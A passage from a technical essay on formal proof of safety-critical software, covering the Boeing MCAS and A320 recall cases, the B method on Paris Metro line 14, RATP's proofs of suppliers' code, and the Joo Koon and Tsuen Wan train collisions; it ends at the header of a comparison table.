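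The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave falsely high readings soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots used the electric trim to bring it back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. Both crews eventually lost control.

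Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. According to Indonesia's 2019 accident report on Lion Air 610, the "major" classification meant that Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

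One of these is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. One branch of the tree for MCAS would have ended in a single faulty sensor. A higher classification would have made relying on that sensor much harder to justify, because a hazardous failure must be "extremely remote" and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

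Boeing also did not test the assumption about pilots realistically. In the simulator, it checked how pilots coped with the tail movement alone, without simulating a failed sensor, which on the accident flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. During development, Boeing had raised the tail's maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation so that MCAS would work at low speeds. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

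The classification probably had less effect on how Boeing's supplier checked the code. A "major" classification by itself requires only Level C, but MCAS shared a computer with other functions, so its code may have been developed to a higher level. Level A would have required more testing, but against the same requirements, which specified that MCAS rely on one sensor and allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly.

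A code proof would have succeeded for the same reason. A design proof would have failed if the specification had ruled out repeated nose-down commands caused by one bad sensor, but under the classification nobody had to write such a specification. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by changing its requirements, so that it now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.

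### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet in smooth air, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, as summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Four weeks later, Airbus warned that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Airbus told airlines to replace software version L104 with the previous version, L103+, and European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026). About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, and soon fewer than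 100 still needed the change.

The suspected cause is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, points out that no solar proton storm was under way in late October and that most specialists thought a cosmic ray more likely than a particle from the sun.

Both hardware and software can correct some of these errors. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, the team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software could restore it from the other two. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that lacked enough protection of this sort and that the computer's other channels did not check. According to a post in the SystemSafety mailing list's *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the computer's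 maker, Thales, reportedly said that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

The investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and the Board does not seem to have published a final report since. Until it does, outsiders cannot be sure whether L104 met its requirements.

An ordinary code proof would have missed this fault because such proofs assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. Developers can drop that assumption by adding an operation to the model that flips any one bit at any time, and then proving that the elevator command stays within safe limits. The proof is simple with three copies, since two always agree. A function with only one copy and no cross-check would fail. Proof could have helped here, but only if the requirements had covered damaged memory.

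### Who deserves credit for the safety record

Regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Rushby shows where this figure could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and the fleet should never experience any of them, each must happen less than once in a billion hours.

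No test can run for a billion hours, and the DO-178 standards do not measure failure rates anyway. They ask for evidence that the software is correct, and for more of it at higher levels. Rushby connects the two with a simple formula, in which "perfect" software is software that will never fail dangerously:

P(failure) = P(software is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Rushby doubts the optimistic reading of the record, which credits Level A alone. That reading implies that no more than one Level A program in a billion was imperfect, even if imperfect software were certain to fail. The incidents up to 2011 suggested a failure rate nearer one in 10 million per hour, or worse. Aircraft also undergo so much testing as complete systems that even an imperfect program might fail less than one time in a thousand. Dividing the failure rate by this figure gives a chance of imperfection of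 about one in 10,000. By this rough estimate, imperfection is 100,000 times more likely than the optimistic reading implies, and other safeguards make up the difference.

Those safeguards include backup systems and pilots, who rescued Malaysia Airlines 124. Thorough investigations of minor incidents also let manufacturers fix faults before they kill anyone. Rushby adds that a small number of experienced companies make most of the software, and that aircraft designs change slowly. Some of these protections may be weakening. Rushby worried about companies outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety work, and Daniels worried about crews becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

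Formal proof deserves very little of the credit, because only a few products have relied on it. The case for crediting the standard as a whole is stronger, but there is no comparison group, since all modern airliners carry software developed under some version of it. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* concludes that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "working" would mean.

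Manufacturers do not publish how many defects they find at each level. The nearest thing to a comparison is Andy German's 2003 analysis of software for the C-130J military transport, which Daniels cites. German used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. The programming language seemed to matter more. C had the highest rate, and SPARK, a language designed to make proof easier, had the lowest, with one anomaly per 250 lines.

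Daniels suggested an experiment on existing open-source software. One team would verify it to Level D while another worked up through Levels C, B and A, and both would record the defects they found and the effort they spent. This would show how many more defects each level finds, but not how many of those defects would have endangered an aircraft.

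## Paris Metro line 14 and the B method

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Its developers used the B method to prove the safety-critical code correct, which even class A1 and EAL7 do not require. Airbus also proves code, but only one function at a time, while B also covers the connections between functions. The line is famous among specialists because its builder, its operator and the company that sells the B tool have all reported a flawless record for the proved software.

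### SACEM and proof after coding

RATP came to the B method through SACEM, the train control system for RER line A, a suburban railway that runs under central Paris. Experts began their proof of SACEM's program only once it was complete, and they found safety bugs that its tests had missed. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report that the program had about 60,000 lines of Modula-2 code.

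Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, describes what the proof involved:

- The team added conditions to the source code stating what had to be true before and after each piece ran, and checked them with a partly automatic tool.
- It rewrote the software's specification in mathematical language.
- It proved by hand that the code, with its added conditions, matched the new specification.

Dolle says this uncovered about twenty design errors. Blanc and Ordioni count more than ten unsafe scenarios, all corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989. Both figures could be right, since not every design error is dangerous. Bonvoisin reports that RATP found no unsafe behaviour in SACEM in its first 26 years of operation.

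The proof was also very expensive, according to Dolle. This was presumably partly because the team had to reconstruct why each piece of code was supposed to be correct, long after the programmers had written it. Writing down the reasons first and proving each step along the way would be cheaper. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had worked on the SACEM proof, invented the B method for this purpose.

In 1993 RATP began paying to turn B's supporting software into an industrial product, called Atelier B. According to the tool's website (Atelier B, 2021), the programme cost €3 million over five years, shared with the French national railways and a transport research institute. In 1995 RATP required Matra Transport International, which later became part of Siemens, to use B for the automatic train protection on its next project, Meteor, the future line 14.

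### From abstract machine to code

A B development starts with an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant and operations. The invariant is a statement about the variables that must always be true. The operations are the only way to change the variables. Developers write all this using sets and logic. At this stage, an operation describes a result without specifying how to reach it. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, explains that it may not contain loops or sequences of steps.

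The developers then refine the machine by writing a more detailed version in which, for example, an array replaces a set and a series of steps replaces a statement of the result. They may do this several times. The final version, called the implementation, uses a restricted language close enough to ordinary programming for a tool to translate it into Ada. An implementation can call the operations of other abstract machines and rely on their specifications, so the developers can divide a large program into many small developments.

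At each stage Atelier B generates proof obligations, the statements that someone must prove for the step to count as correct. Most of them say one of three things:

- The starting values of the variables satisfy the invariant.
- Each operation preserves the invariant.
- Each refinement does only what the more abstract version allows.

Atelier B tries to prove each proof obligation automatically, and a person guides it through the ones it cannot prove alone. If nobody can prove an obligation, the developers may have made a mistake or left out a fact that the proof needs.

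### A worked example with one train per block

Railways divide track into blocks and allow only one train in a block at a time. A small invented machine for this rule has a single variable, *held*, which is a set of pairs. The pair (t, b) means that train t holds block b. The invariant is:

if (t, b) and (u, b) are both in *held*, then t = u

At the start *held* is empty, so the invariant is true. Suppose a developer first specifies the operation *grant(t, b)* as "add the pair (t, b) to *held*". The proof obligation is to assume that the invariant was true beforehand and show that it is still true afterwards. Blocks other than b are easy, because nothing about them has changed. For block b, the prover has to show that no other train already held it, and nothing in the specification says so. If train 7 holds block 12 and train 9 asks for it, both end up holding it. The proof fails, and the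 developer changes the operation:

if no train holds b, add (t, b) and answer yes; otherwise change nothing and answer no

The proof now succeeds, because t is the only train holding b if the answer is yes, and *held* is unchanged if the answer is no.

The refinement replaces the set with an array called *holder*, which has one entry for each block. The entry is the number of the train holding the block, or 0 if the block is free. A linking invariant connects the two versions: for every train t, the pair (t, b) is in *held* exactly when *holder[b]* = t. The operation becomes:

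if *holder[b]* = 0, set *holder[b]* to t and answer yes; otherwise answer no

By the linking invariant, *holder[b]* is 0 exactly when no train holds b, so both versions always give the same answer. When the answer is yes, the set gains a pair and the array gains the matching entry, so the invariant remains true.

Suppose the programmer forgets the test and always writes t into *holder[b]*. Each array entry has room for only one train, so a search of the array for blocks with two trains would find none. The refinement proof would still fail, because with train 7 in block 12, the specification does not admit train 9, while the code overwrites the 7 with a 9. The software would then have no record of train 7, which is still on the track.

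Even for the correct version, the proof covers only the software's records. An operation that releases a block would preserve the invariant even if the last carriage were still inside. A version of *grant* that refused every request would also preserve it, although no train would ever move. To rule out early release, the developers would have to add the trains' positions to the model and state how the sensors report them. The real system was more elaborate. It divided the track into "virtual blocks" and recalculated each block's state every cycle from track sensors, position messages from the trains and the block's previous state (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000, *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*).

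Dolle gives another example, in which a train must brake if any part of it is in a forbidden zone. The specification treats the train and the zone as sets of points and requires emergency braking whenever they overlap. In the refinement, the train stretches from a to b and the zone from c to d, and the code compares these four numbers. In one branch, the train need not brake if b ≤ c. Dolle leaves the proof to the reader, but the branch cannot be proved as printed. If b equals c, the end of the train is on the first point of the zone, so the sets overlap and the train must brake. This may be a misprint or a deliberate trap. A prover would fail to prove that branch, but a tester would find the error only by placing a train exactly on the boundary.

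### The Meteor project in figures

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), the developers' own account, describes the use of B for the safety-critical software in the ground, line and on-board control units. This software controlled how the trains ran and stopped, and when the train and platform doors opened. It made up a third of the whole program, according to Abrial's *Formal Methods*, and the other two thirds had no B proof.

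Abrial, who cites the developers' paper, gives these figures for the proved part:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% |
| Proved with human guidance | 8.1% (about 2,250) |
| Effort on the guided proofs | 7.1 person-months |

Later accounts usually round the first figure to "over 110,000". Boulanger and Gallardo confirm that the developers proved every obligation.

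Abrial calculated the 7.1 person-months by assuming that one person completes 15 guided proofs a day, not from recorded hours. The figure leaves out the work of writing 115,000 lines of B, redoing proofs after changes and training the team. By comparison, specialists on the Encrypted Packet Interface managed two to six lines a day, and even at six, one person would have needed about 60 years to verify 86,000 lines. Abrial's figure shows that guiding the prover had become a manageable job, but it doesn't measure the total effort the project took.

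Abrial does not count the errors that failed proofs exposed during development. They would be hard to count because a developer who cannot prove an obligation corrects the model, often before any Ada code exists. SACEM's errors were easier to count because its program was finished before the proof began.

Proof replaced some testing. The developers ran no unit tests, and Boulanger and Gallardo say that the usual unit, integration and function tests were reduced to function tests alone. Dolle explains that in Siemens' later practice, unit tests are unnecessary because they compare code with its detailed design, a comparison the proof already covers. Function tests are still necessary because somebody has to translate the written specification into B and may get it wrong. Siemens therefore bases those tests on the written specification and never on the B model.

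### The vital coded processor

The proof ends with the B implementation. A translator then turns the B into Ada, a compiler turns the Ada into machine code, and a processor runs that code near motors and power cables that can disturb electronics. Line 14 guarded against faults in these steps with the vital coded processor, a technique that SACEM's developers had created in the 1980s. It checks the software's calculations while the train is running.

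The software stores every safety-related variable as two numbers. One is the ordinary value, X, and the other is a control number, C, which Dolle defines as

C = B + D − (2^k × X mod A)

A and 2^k are large constants. B is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations that produced it, and D is a number that changes every cycle. If the control number C is correct, then 2^k × X + C leaves the same remainder as B + D when divided by A. This remainder does not depend on the value X, so a checker only needs to know the expected signature, not the expected value.

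For example, let A = 97, 2^k = 128, B = 20, D = 3 and X = 5. Then 128 × 5 = 640, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 97, so C = 23 − 58 = −35. The check adds 640 and −35 to get 605, which leaves the expected remainder of 23. If electrical interference flips one bit and turns the 5 into a 7, the sum becomes 896 − 35 = 861, which leaves 85 instead of 23, so the checker detects the fault.

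The same check catches compiler errors. If the program adds X and Y, the signature of the result should combine those of X and Y. A separate tool computes this expected signature in advance from the source code. If a compiler error makes the program fetch W instead of Y, the result has the wrong signature, even if W and Y happen to have the same value. The changing number D also catches faults in which the program uses a value left over from an earlier cycle.

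At the end of each cycle, special hardware compares the signatures and, if they differ, sets every output to its most restrictive state. On Line 14, a cycle lasted 350 milliseconds. In the toy version, about one random error in 97 would go undetected. Siemens uses an A of around 10^14, which reduces the chance to about one in 10^14.

*Formally verified source code optimization for safety critical software* (Ouédraogo, Ilik and Straßburger, 2023) describes how Siemens extends this protection to the translation from B. Two separately written translators each produce an Ada program. One program goes to the compiler and the other to the tool that predicts signatures. If one translator makes a mistake that the other does not, the signatures will disagree when the software runs. The protection depends on the tools not sharing an error. Dolle defends that assumption for the compiler and the signature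 tool on the grounds that one is a commercial product and the other was specially written.

CompCert also ensures that machine code matches its source code, but it does so by proving the compiler correct in advance. That proof doesn't protect against a cosmic ray changing a number in memory, as may have happened on the JetBlue A320. The coded processor is designed to catch such a change and can respond by stopping the train, which is usually safe on a metro but impossible for an aircraft in flight.

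The coded processor checks only that the machine executes the program correctly, so it cannot detect an error in the B itself or protect against a faulty proof. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) note that Atelier B was not itself developed formally. They also describe a typical train control project in which engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover. The tool proved 85 percent of those rules automatically, and people had to prove the rest by hand. A false rule could let the prover accept a false statement about the program, and the coded processor would not detect the resulting error.

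Dolle mentions two further limits. B cannot directly express real-time deadlines, so developers have to assume that the hardware starts the software at regular intervals. The parts that exchange data with the outside, including those that hold the track description, have no B implementations.

### What RATP's own tests found

While Matra was developing the software, a separate RATP team validated it with different methods rather than relying on Matra's proof. The team wrote down properties the software had to satisfy, built 23 models of its safety functions, and ran more than 5,000 tests on benches that simulated the line. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. They add that the developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the latest release.

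The team also checked the data describing the track and trains, which the developers kept separate from the code. A tool traced the data in each control unit back to the original description of the line and compared the two. This check alone exposed "a great many errors".

### "No bugs were detected"

Lecomte and colleagues, who work for CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, write that no bugs appeared in the line 14 software after the proof was complete, whether in validation, on-site testing or service. Lecomte said the same in 2007, adding that the software was still at version 1.0. Dolle wrote that year that nobody had observed an anomaly in software developed this way since line 14 opened. Bonvoisin, of RATP, wrote in 2016 that the software had "never needed any modification".

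These accounts come from the tool's seller, the system's builder and the operator that paid for the tool's development, all of which had reason to be proud of the project. RATP's account is the strongest evidence, because it ran the trains and would have suffered from any failure. But its statement differs slightly from the others, since an operator may choose to tolerate a minor bug rather than modify certified software.

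The claim about validation is hard to reconcile with the 110 anomalies that RATP's team found. Boulanger and Gallardo do not describe the anomalies. Some may have been specification errors that the code faithfully reproduced, which the 400 criticisms make plausible. Others may have been in the unproved interfaces, or in versions that RATP tested before Matra had finished the proof. In any of these cases, CLEARSY's statement could be true if "bug" means a place where the finished code departs from its B specification. Passengers would probably define the word more broadly, because a wrong specification can also cause a collision.

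The survey *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) deliberately avoids the term "bug-free", partly for this reason. Even RATP's praise at the time was a little more careful than the later claims. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert, a senior RATP official, calling the software "almost perfect the first time". He said this in April 1998, six months before the line opened, so he was commenting on development and testing, not service.

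The statement also covers only the proved third of the software, so it does not rule out faults in the rest, which could have delayed trains without endangering anyone. It does not cover the track data either. RATP extended the line in 2003 and 2007, and the software stayed at version 1.0, presumably because only the data had to change.

The original system's service record has ended. RATP hired Siemens in 2018 to replace it, and Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* says that the new system began carrying passengers on 26 February 2024. Four months later, CLEARSY wrote that the line's control software, "initially developed using the B formal method", continued to guarantee its safety, but the 1998 system had already been replaced. Siemens has long used B for its newer systems, so the method may well still protect the line's passengers, but the old program's 25 years of service don't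 count toward the new program's record. The last detailed version of the no-bug statement dates from 2020, so it covers about 21 years of service.

That record is impressive, but too short to demonstrate the level of safety such systems aim for. If the 17 trains Abrial mentions had run 20 hours a day for 21 years, they would have accumulated about 2.6 million train-hours. With no dangerous failures in that time, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such failures was below about one per million hours. Siemens quotes a target of less than one per billion hours for a later system in New York.

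It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to proof during development. SACEM, which RATP's experts proved only after the programmers had finished, had an equally clean safety record over 26 years, and it also ran on a coded processor. B's clearer advantage over the SACEM approach was that Matra could find its mistakes while writing the software and did not have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished program.

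## Railway signalling after line 14, in projects and in service

After line 14, B spread mainly through two manufacturers, Siemens and Alstom, which reused proved software from one metro to the next. Both sell communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions by radio and a trackside computer, called a zone controller, sends each train a limit on how far it may go.

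### How far B spread

The developers of the driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport also used B, producing 183,000 lines of code and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to guide only 3.3 percent of the proofs, compared with 8.1 percent on line 14. Siemens then adapted its line 14 methods for New York's Canarsie line, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the track. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports the Siemens team's conclusion that the whole development cost less than a conventional one. The paper gives no figures for this claim, and one co-author works for CLEARSY, which sells the B tool.

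Alstom's main product, Urbalis 400, is the most widely used. CLEARSY's *Formal Methods in Action in the Railways* (2020), citing Alstom, reports that it is installed in more than 100 metros, covers 1,250 km of track and has 25 percent of the CBTC market. The 100 are probably lines, as ter Beek and colleagues say, because an average of about 12.5 km would be very short for a whole metro network. As on line 14, manufacturers use B only for the safety-critical functions.

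Nobody seems to have published the share of SIL4 signalling built without B. If Alstom's figure is right, B's share of CBTC is above a quarter, because Siemens uses it too. But other large suppliers, including Thales and Ansaldo, used other methods. SIL4 also covers interlockings, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes through a junction. Engineers who prove interlockings correct mostly use model checking. B's share of all SIL4 signalling is therefore probably well below half.

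The railway standards have never required suppliers to use B or any other formal method, although ter Beek and colleagues in one passage call formal methods "mandatory" under EN 50128. Its successor, EN 50716, extends the rules to software on trains and puts more emphasis on modelling. The models may be formal or semi-formal, so a supplier can use modelling without doing any formal proof.

### Why RATP turned to proving finished software

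European procurement rules kept RATP from requiring B in later tenders, because only Alstom and Siemens were using it in the early 2000s. Bonvoisin says RATP got round this by asking for B or an equivalent method, but Blanc and Ordioni say RATP had to remove that clause too. Both accounts could be right if RATP dropped the clause after a few tenders.

RATP's solution was to prove software after the suppliers had written it, as its experts had done by hand for SACEM. RATP specified a tool called Prover Certifier, which combines model checking with proof by induction, and tried it alongside ordinary tests on line 3bis in 2009. Thales used the tool for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, and Ansaldo used it for the line 3 zone controller. Neither company had to change how it developed software.

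From 2010 RATP also carried out such proofs itself, using a method it calls PERF. Its software assessment laboratory, which has about 25 people, works as follows:

- A translator converts the supplier's source code into HLL, a language that describes how each variable changes from one cycle to the next.
- Engineers write the safety properties in HLL and state their assumptions about the outside world, such as which messages a train can send.
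- A proof engine tries to prove each property by induction, from one cycle to the next.

The engine may prove the property, find a sequence of events that violates it, or do neither. An invented junction shows how the third result can arise. Two routes, A and B, cross each other, and each has a signal. A variable called *lock* records which route is in use. In each cycle, the software either changes *lock*, which it can do only if both signals are red, or changes one signal, which may turn green only if *lock* names its route. The property to prove is that the two signals are never green together.

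This property is true, but the induction fails. Suppose B's signal is green, A's is red and *lock* names A. The property holds in this state, but the software may then turn A's signal green, so that both are green. The real software can never reach the first state, but the engine does not rule it out. An engineer therefore adds the lemma that a signal is green only if *lock* names its route. The lemma is true at the start, when both signals are red, and both kinds of step preserve it. Since *lock* can name only one route at a time, the original property follows.

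### What the proofs found

Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, early enough for RATP to have them fixed before the system opened. This is strong evidence that proof can find faults in SIL4 software that tests miss. It would be stronger if RATP had published the number of bugs and what they could have caused.

The first proof on a project costs about as much as conventional validation, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Rechecking a new version is much cheaper. Bonvoisin estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation workload by about 25 percent.

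Blanc and Ordioni warn that the method's proofs can be long and inconclusive, even on servers with a terabyte of memory, and that the translators are hard to use on handwritten C and Ada. In a research project with CLEARSY, RATP studied the software that locates trains. Describing the track for one of line 5's five zone controllers took 150,000 lines of HLL, so the researchers replaced this description with general rules, such as that each set of points belongs to only one track section. A proof based on these rules covers every line that obeys them, but someone still has to check each line's data against them.

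Other railways have begun formally verifying their suppliers' equipment. Since 2023 the French national railway, SNCF, has used the S3 model checker to verify new interlockings from Hitachi and Thales. RATP has used the same tool since 2024 on a new family of interlockings built from relays.

### Checking the track data

Proofs of the software do not cover the data describing each line, such as speed limits and the positions of signals and points. CLEARSY says that engineers used to spend several months checking up to 100,000 data items against 1,000 rules by hand.

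One of these rules might be that every signal must stand at least 100 metres before the points it protects. In the B language, engineers can write this as a statement about all signals and points:

for every signal s and set of points p that it protects, position(p) − position(s) ≥ 100

If the data puts a signal at 1,250 metres and its points at 1,320, the difference is 70 metres and the tool reports an error. Checking data is far easier than proving a program, because the tool only has to test a finite list of cases. The checks are also simple to change. RATP's earlier checking programs had the rules built into their code, so its engineers had to rewrite much of the program for each new line. With OVADO, which RATP redesigned for general use in 2009, they edit the rules instead.

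Siemens built a similar tool on ProB, a model checker for B. In an early test on deliberately corrupted data, it found the three errors engineers expected and a fourth, a real defect that manual review had missed. Alstom has used data validation on more than 20 metros and tramways, and Thales and General Electric have also used it. Formal checking of data has therefore spread to companies that do not develop their software with B.

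CLEARSY says that a complete project can be validated in a couple of hours, but also that the method is up to ten times faster than checking by hand. The second figure is a smaller gain, presumably because it includes the time needed to write the rules. The tool cannot check the data against the real track, so if a surveyor recorded a signal at 1,210 metres when it stands at 1,250, the data would still pass.

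### Proving the safety of a whole system

A proof in B shows that a program meets its specification, but not that all the specifications together keep trains apart. CLEARSY studied this question for New York's Flushing line using Event-B, a version of B for describing whole systems. It aimed to prove that trains could not collide, run over unlocked points or exceed the speed limit. Sabatier and Burdy (2013) explain in *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing Vérification formelle système* that the proof assumes each subsystem has its required properties and derives the safety of the whole system from them.

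A simplified example has one train following another. Positions are in metres, measured in the direction of travel. The argument needs three assumptions:

- The second train's on-board computer always stops it before its limit.
- The zone controller never sets that limit beyond its estimate of where the first train's rear is.
- The estimated rear is never ahead of the real rear.

Together they give

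front of second train ≤ limit ≤ estimated rear of first train ≤ real rear of first train

so the trains cannot collide. The proof is short, but it makes people examine the assumptions. If the first train can roll backwards after reporting its position, for example, the third assumption may be false. The designers then have to limit the rolling and add a safety margin.

CLEARSY reused much of its model for a second New York project with a different interlocking, and says this halved the effort. It calls the projects "line 7" and "Flushing", which are two names for the same line, so the comparison is hard to check.

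In Paris, RATP had a special reason to want such a proof, because its Octys system lets one manufacturer's on-board equipment work with another's trackside equipment, and no single supplier could vouch for the combination. RATP started the project in April 2016 and expected it to take about 20 months. CLEARSY (2021) reports that the work on lines 3 and 5 led to additions to the specification. Ter Beek and colleagues write that turning informal arguments into formal ones often revealed gaps or unstated assumptions. Neither CLEARSY nor RATP seems to have published how many gaps were found or how large the team was.

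A proof of this kind can also extend what has been proved about software already developed with B. Alstom's proof for the Urbalis 400 zone controller showed that the code followed its specification, but not that the specified algorithm kept trains safe. A later Event-B model related the trains' real positions to the protected zones that the software calculated around them.

CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) reports that Atelier B has been certified for system-level proofs at SIL4 and that engineers have also applied the approach to SNCF's Marseille–Ventimiglia line. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to help with such work by drafting formal requirements and suggesting lemmas. A prover can reject a false lemma, but people would still have to check the drafted requirements.

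### The Joo Koon collision

On 15 November 2017 a train in Singapore hit the rear of another at Joo Koon station and injured 37 people, including four of the operator's staff. A new Thales CBTC system controlled the trains on an extension of the East-West Line, while the rest of the line still used the old signalling.

The new system was supposed to keep a protective "bubble" around each train. According to *Joo Koon Train Collision*, on the enthusiasts' site Land Transport Guru, which quotes official statements, the first train had a fault before it left the depot. Its two on-board controllers had probably lost contact with each other, so the system recorded the train as having three cars instead of six. Thales had provided a second layer of protection for faults like this. Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, reported from the regulator's findings that the train lost this protection too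 when it passed a trackside circuit that was incompatible with the new system.

The train behind had been stationary, but it started moving and its driver could not stop it in time. Khaw (2018) said in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the failures had to happen in a specific order, which Thales had not anticipated. Drivers and control room staff did not know that the protection could disappear.

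In his written reply (2018), Khaw said the root cause was a "software logic issue" and that the failure conditions arose from running two signalling systems on one line. This suggests a fault in the design and its interfaces rather than a coding error. The replies do not describe how Thales developed the software.

A code proof would not have helped if the specification had the same gap. A system-level proof might have, because it would have needed the third assumption in the example above. If the system treats a six-car train as a three-car train, it will place the rear too far forward. But the proof would have exposed this error only if the engineers had allowed for lost contact between controllers and for the incompatible circuit.

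### The Tsuen Wan collision

Two trains without passengers collided during a drill on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line at 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019. One was leaving Central station over a crossover, a connection between two parallel tracks, when the other ran into it at 19 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

The contractor was a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, but Thales supplied the software, which did not come from Alstom's B developments. Each area had three zone controllers. The second kept an exact copy of the first's data and could take over at once. The operator, MTR, had asked for a third in case both failed. To keep a data error from spreading to all three, the designers had the third rebuild some of its data when it took over, including the list of places where trains' paths could conflict.

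*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, traces a collision between two trains during testing to a programming error in a change made in July 2017. When the third controller took over, it never ran the routine that should have rebuilt its data. The crossover at Central was missing from that data, so the controller let both trains enter.

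The design documents did not mention that the third controller would have to rebuild this data, so the people checking the software had nothing to compare the code with. Nobody had fully simulated conflicting routes after such a takeover either. One of EMSD's consultants concluded that the requirements management, safety management and software development did not comply with EN 50128 and its companion standard EN 50129, both of which the contract required them to follow.

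MTR's own safety assessor had raised the alarm months earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Thales introduces the error |
| October 2018 | The assessor warns that weaknesses in safety assurance could lead to unsafe incidents |
| 6 February 2019 | The assessor doubts that the system fully meets international standards |
| 16 February 2019 | Drills begin |
| Late February 2019 | MTR postpones the opening by six months but continues the drills |
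| 5 March 2019 | The assessor repeats the February warning |
| 18 March 2019 | The trains collide during the ninth drill |

The assessor was responsible for deciding whether the system was safe for passengers, but not whether it was ready for test trains. The consultant also found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills. EMSD criticised MTR for relying too heavily on its contractor. The line was due to switch to the new system in May 2018, but in late 2022 MTR expected the switch in 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

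Proof should catch this sort of coding error. An attempt to prove that two trains can never occupy the same crossover would have failed on the takeover case, provided the engineers had stated the property for every crossover on the real track. If they had stated it only for the crossovers in the controller's list, the proof would have succeeded, because Central's crossover was not on the list.

### Failures in systems developed with B

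No official investigation seems to have blamed an accident on software developed with B. The Siemens system on Hong Kong's East Rail line may be an example of a less serious failure of such software. EMSD's *Highlights of RB's work* (2020) records that during tests in May 2020, the traffic supervision system went blank, a train passed a red signal and the interlocking shut down. That September, MTR postponed the new system's opening a day before it was due. International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review* reports that a new link between two supervision modules had overloaded, which could have sent a train along the wrong route.

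Neither account mentions B, and manufacturers usually do not prove supervision software. Other equipment should still prevent a collision if a train goes the wrong way. At most, the case shows that a company known for B can have serious trouble with the rest of a system.

The absence of accidents is encouraging, given that Urbalis 400 alone runs on about 100 lines. But manufacturers do not publish the dangerous faults they find and correct before anyone gets hurt, so there may have been near misses that are not on the public record.

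### Why the record does not isolate the effect of B

Joo Koon and Tsuen Wan are a poor comparison group for B. The Tsuen Wan developers did not follow the process that SIL4 requires, so their failure is weak evidence about SIL4 engineering done properly without B. The Joo Koon fault came from a combination of events that its designers had not foreseen and that a team using B could also have missed. Similar problems occur outside metros. *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, covers six incidents in which people had misapplied design standards or testing processes introduced after the Clapham Junction crash, which killed 35 people.

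The successful B projects had advantages besides B. Siemens and Alstom reused mature products, and in Paris their customer had its own laboratory to check the software. A fair comparison would need accident rates per train-hour for similar systems with and without B, and nobody seems to have published such rates.

PERF comes closer to a fair test, because RATP applied it to software that had already passed the suppliers' own validation. Its results support adding formal proof to normal SIL4 work, but they don't show that developing software in B from the start works better than proving it afterwards. RATP may be able to test this, because *B-PERFect* describes extending PERF to software developed with B. The same assessors could then apply the same method to software developed with and without B. If RATP published how many unsafe bugs they found in each, outsiders could begin to measure what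 B itself contributes.

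## How the regimes compare on uptake, cost and failure

The table covers only systems whose developers used proof, not everything certified at the same level.

| Regime | Size of what developers proved | Property proved | Products | Time to certificate | Who paid | What became of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
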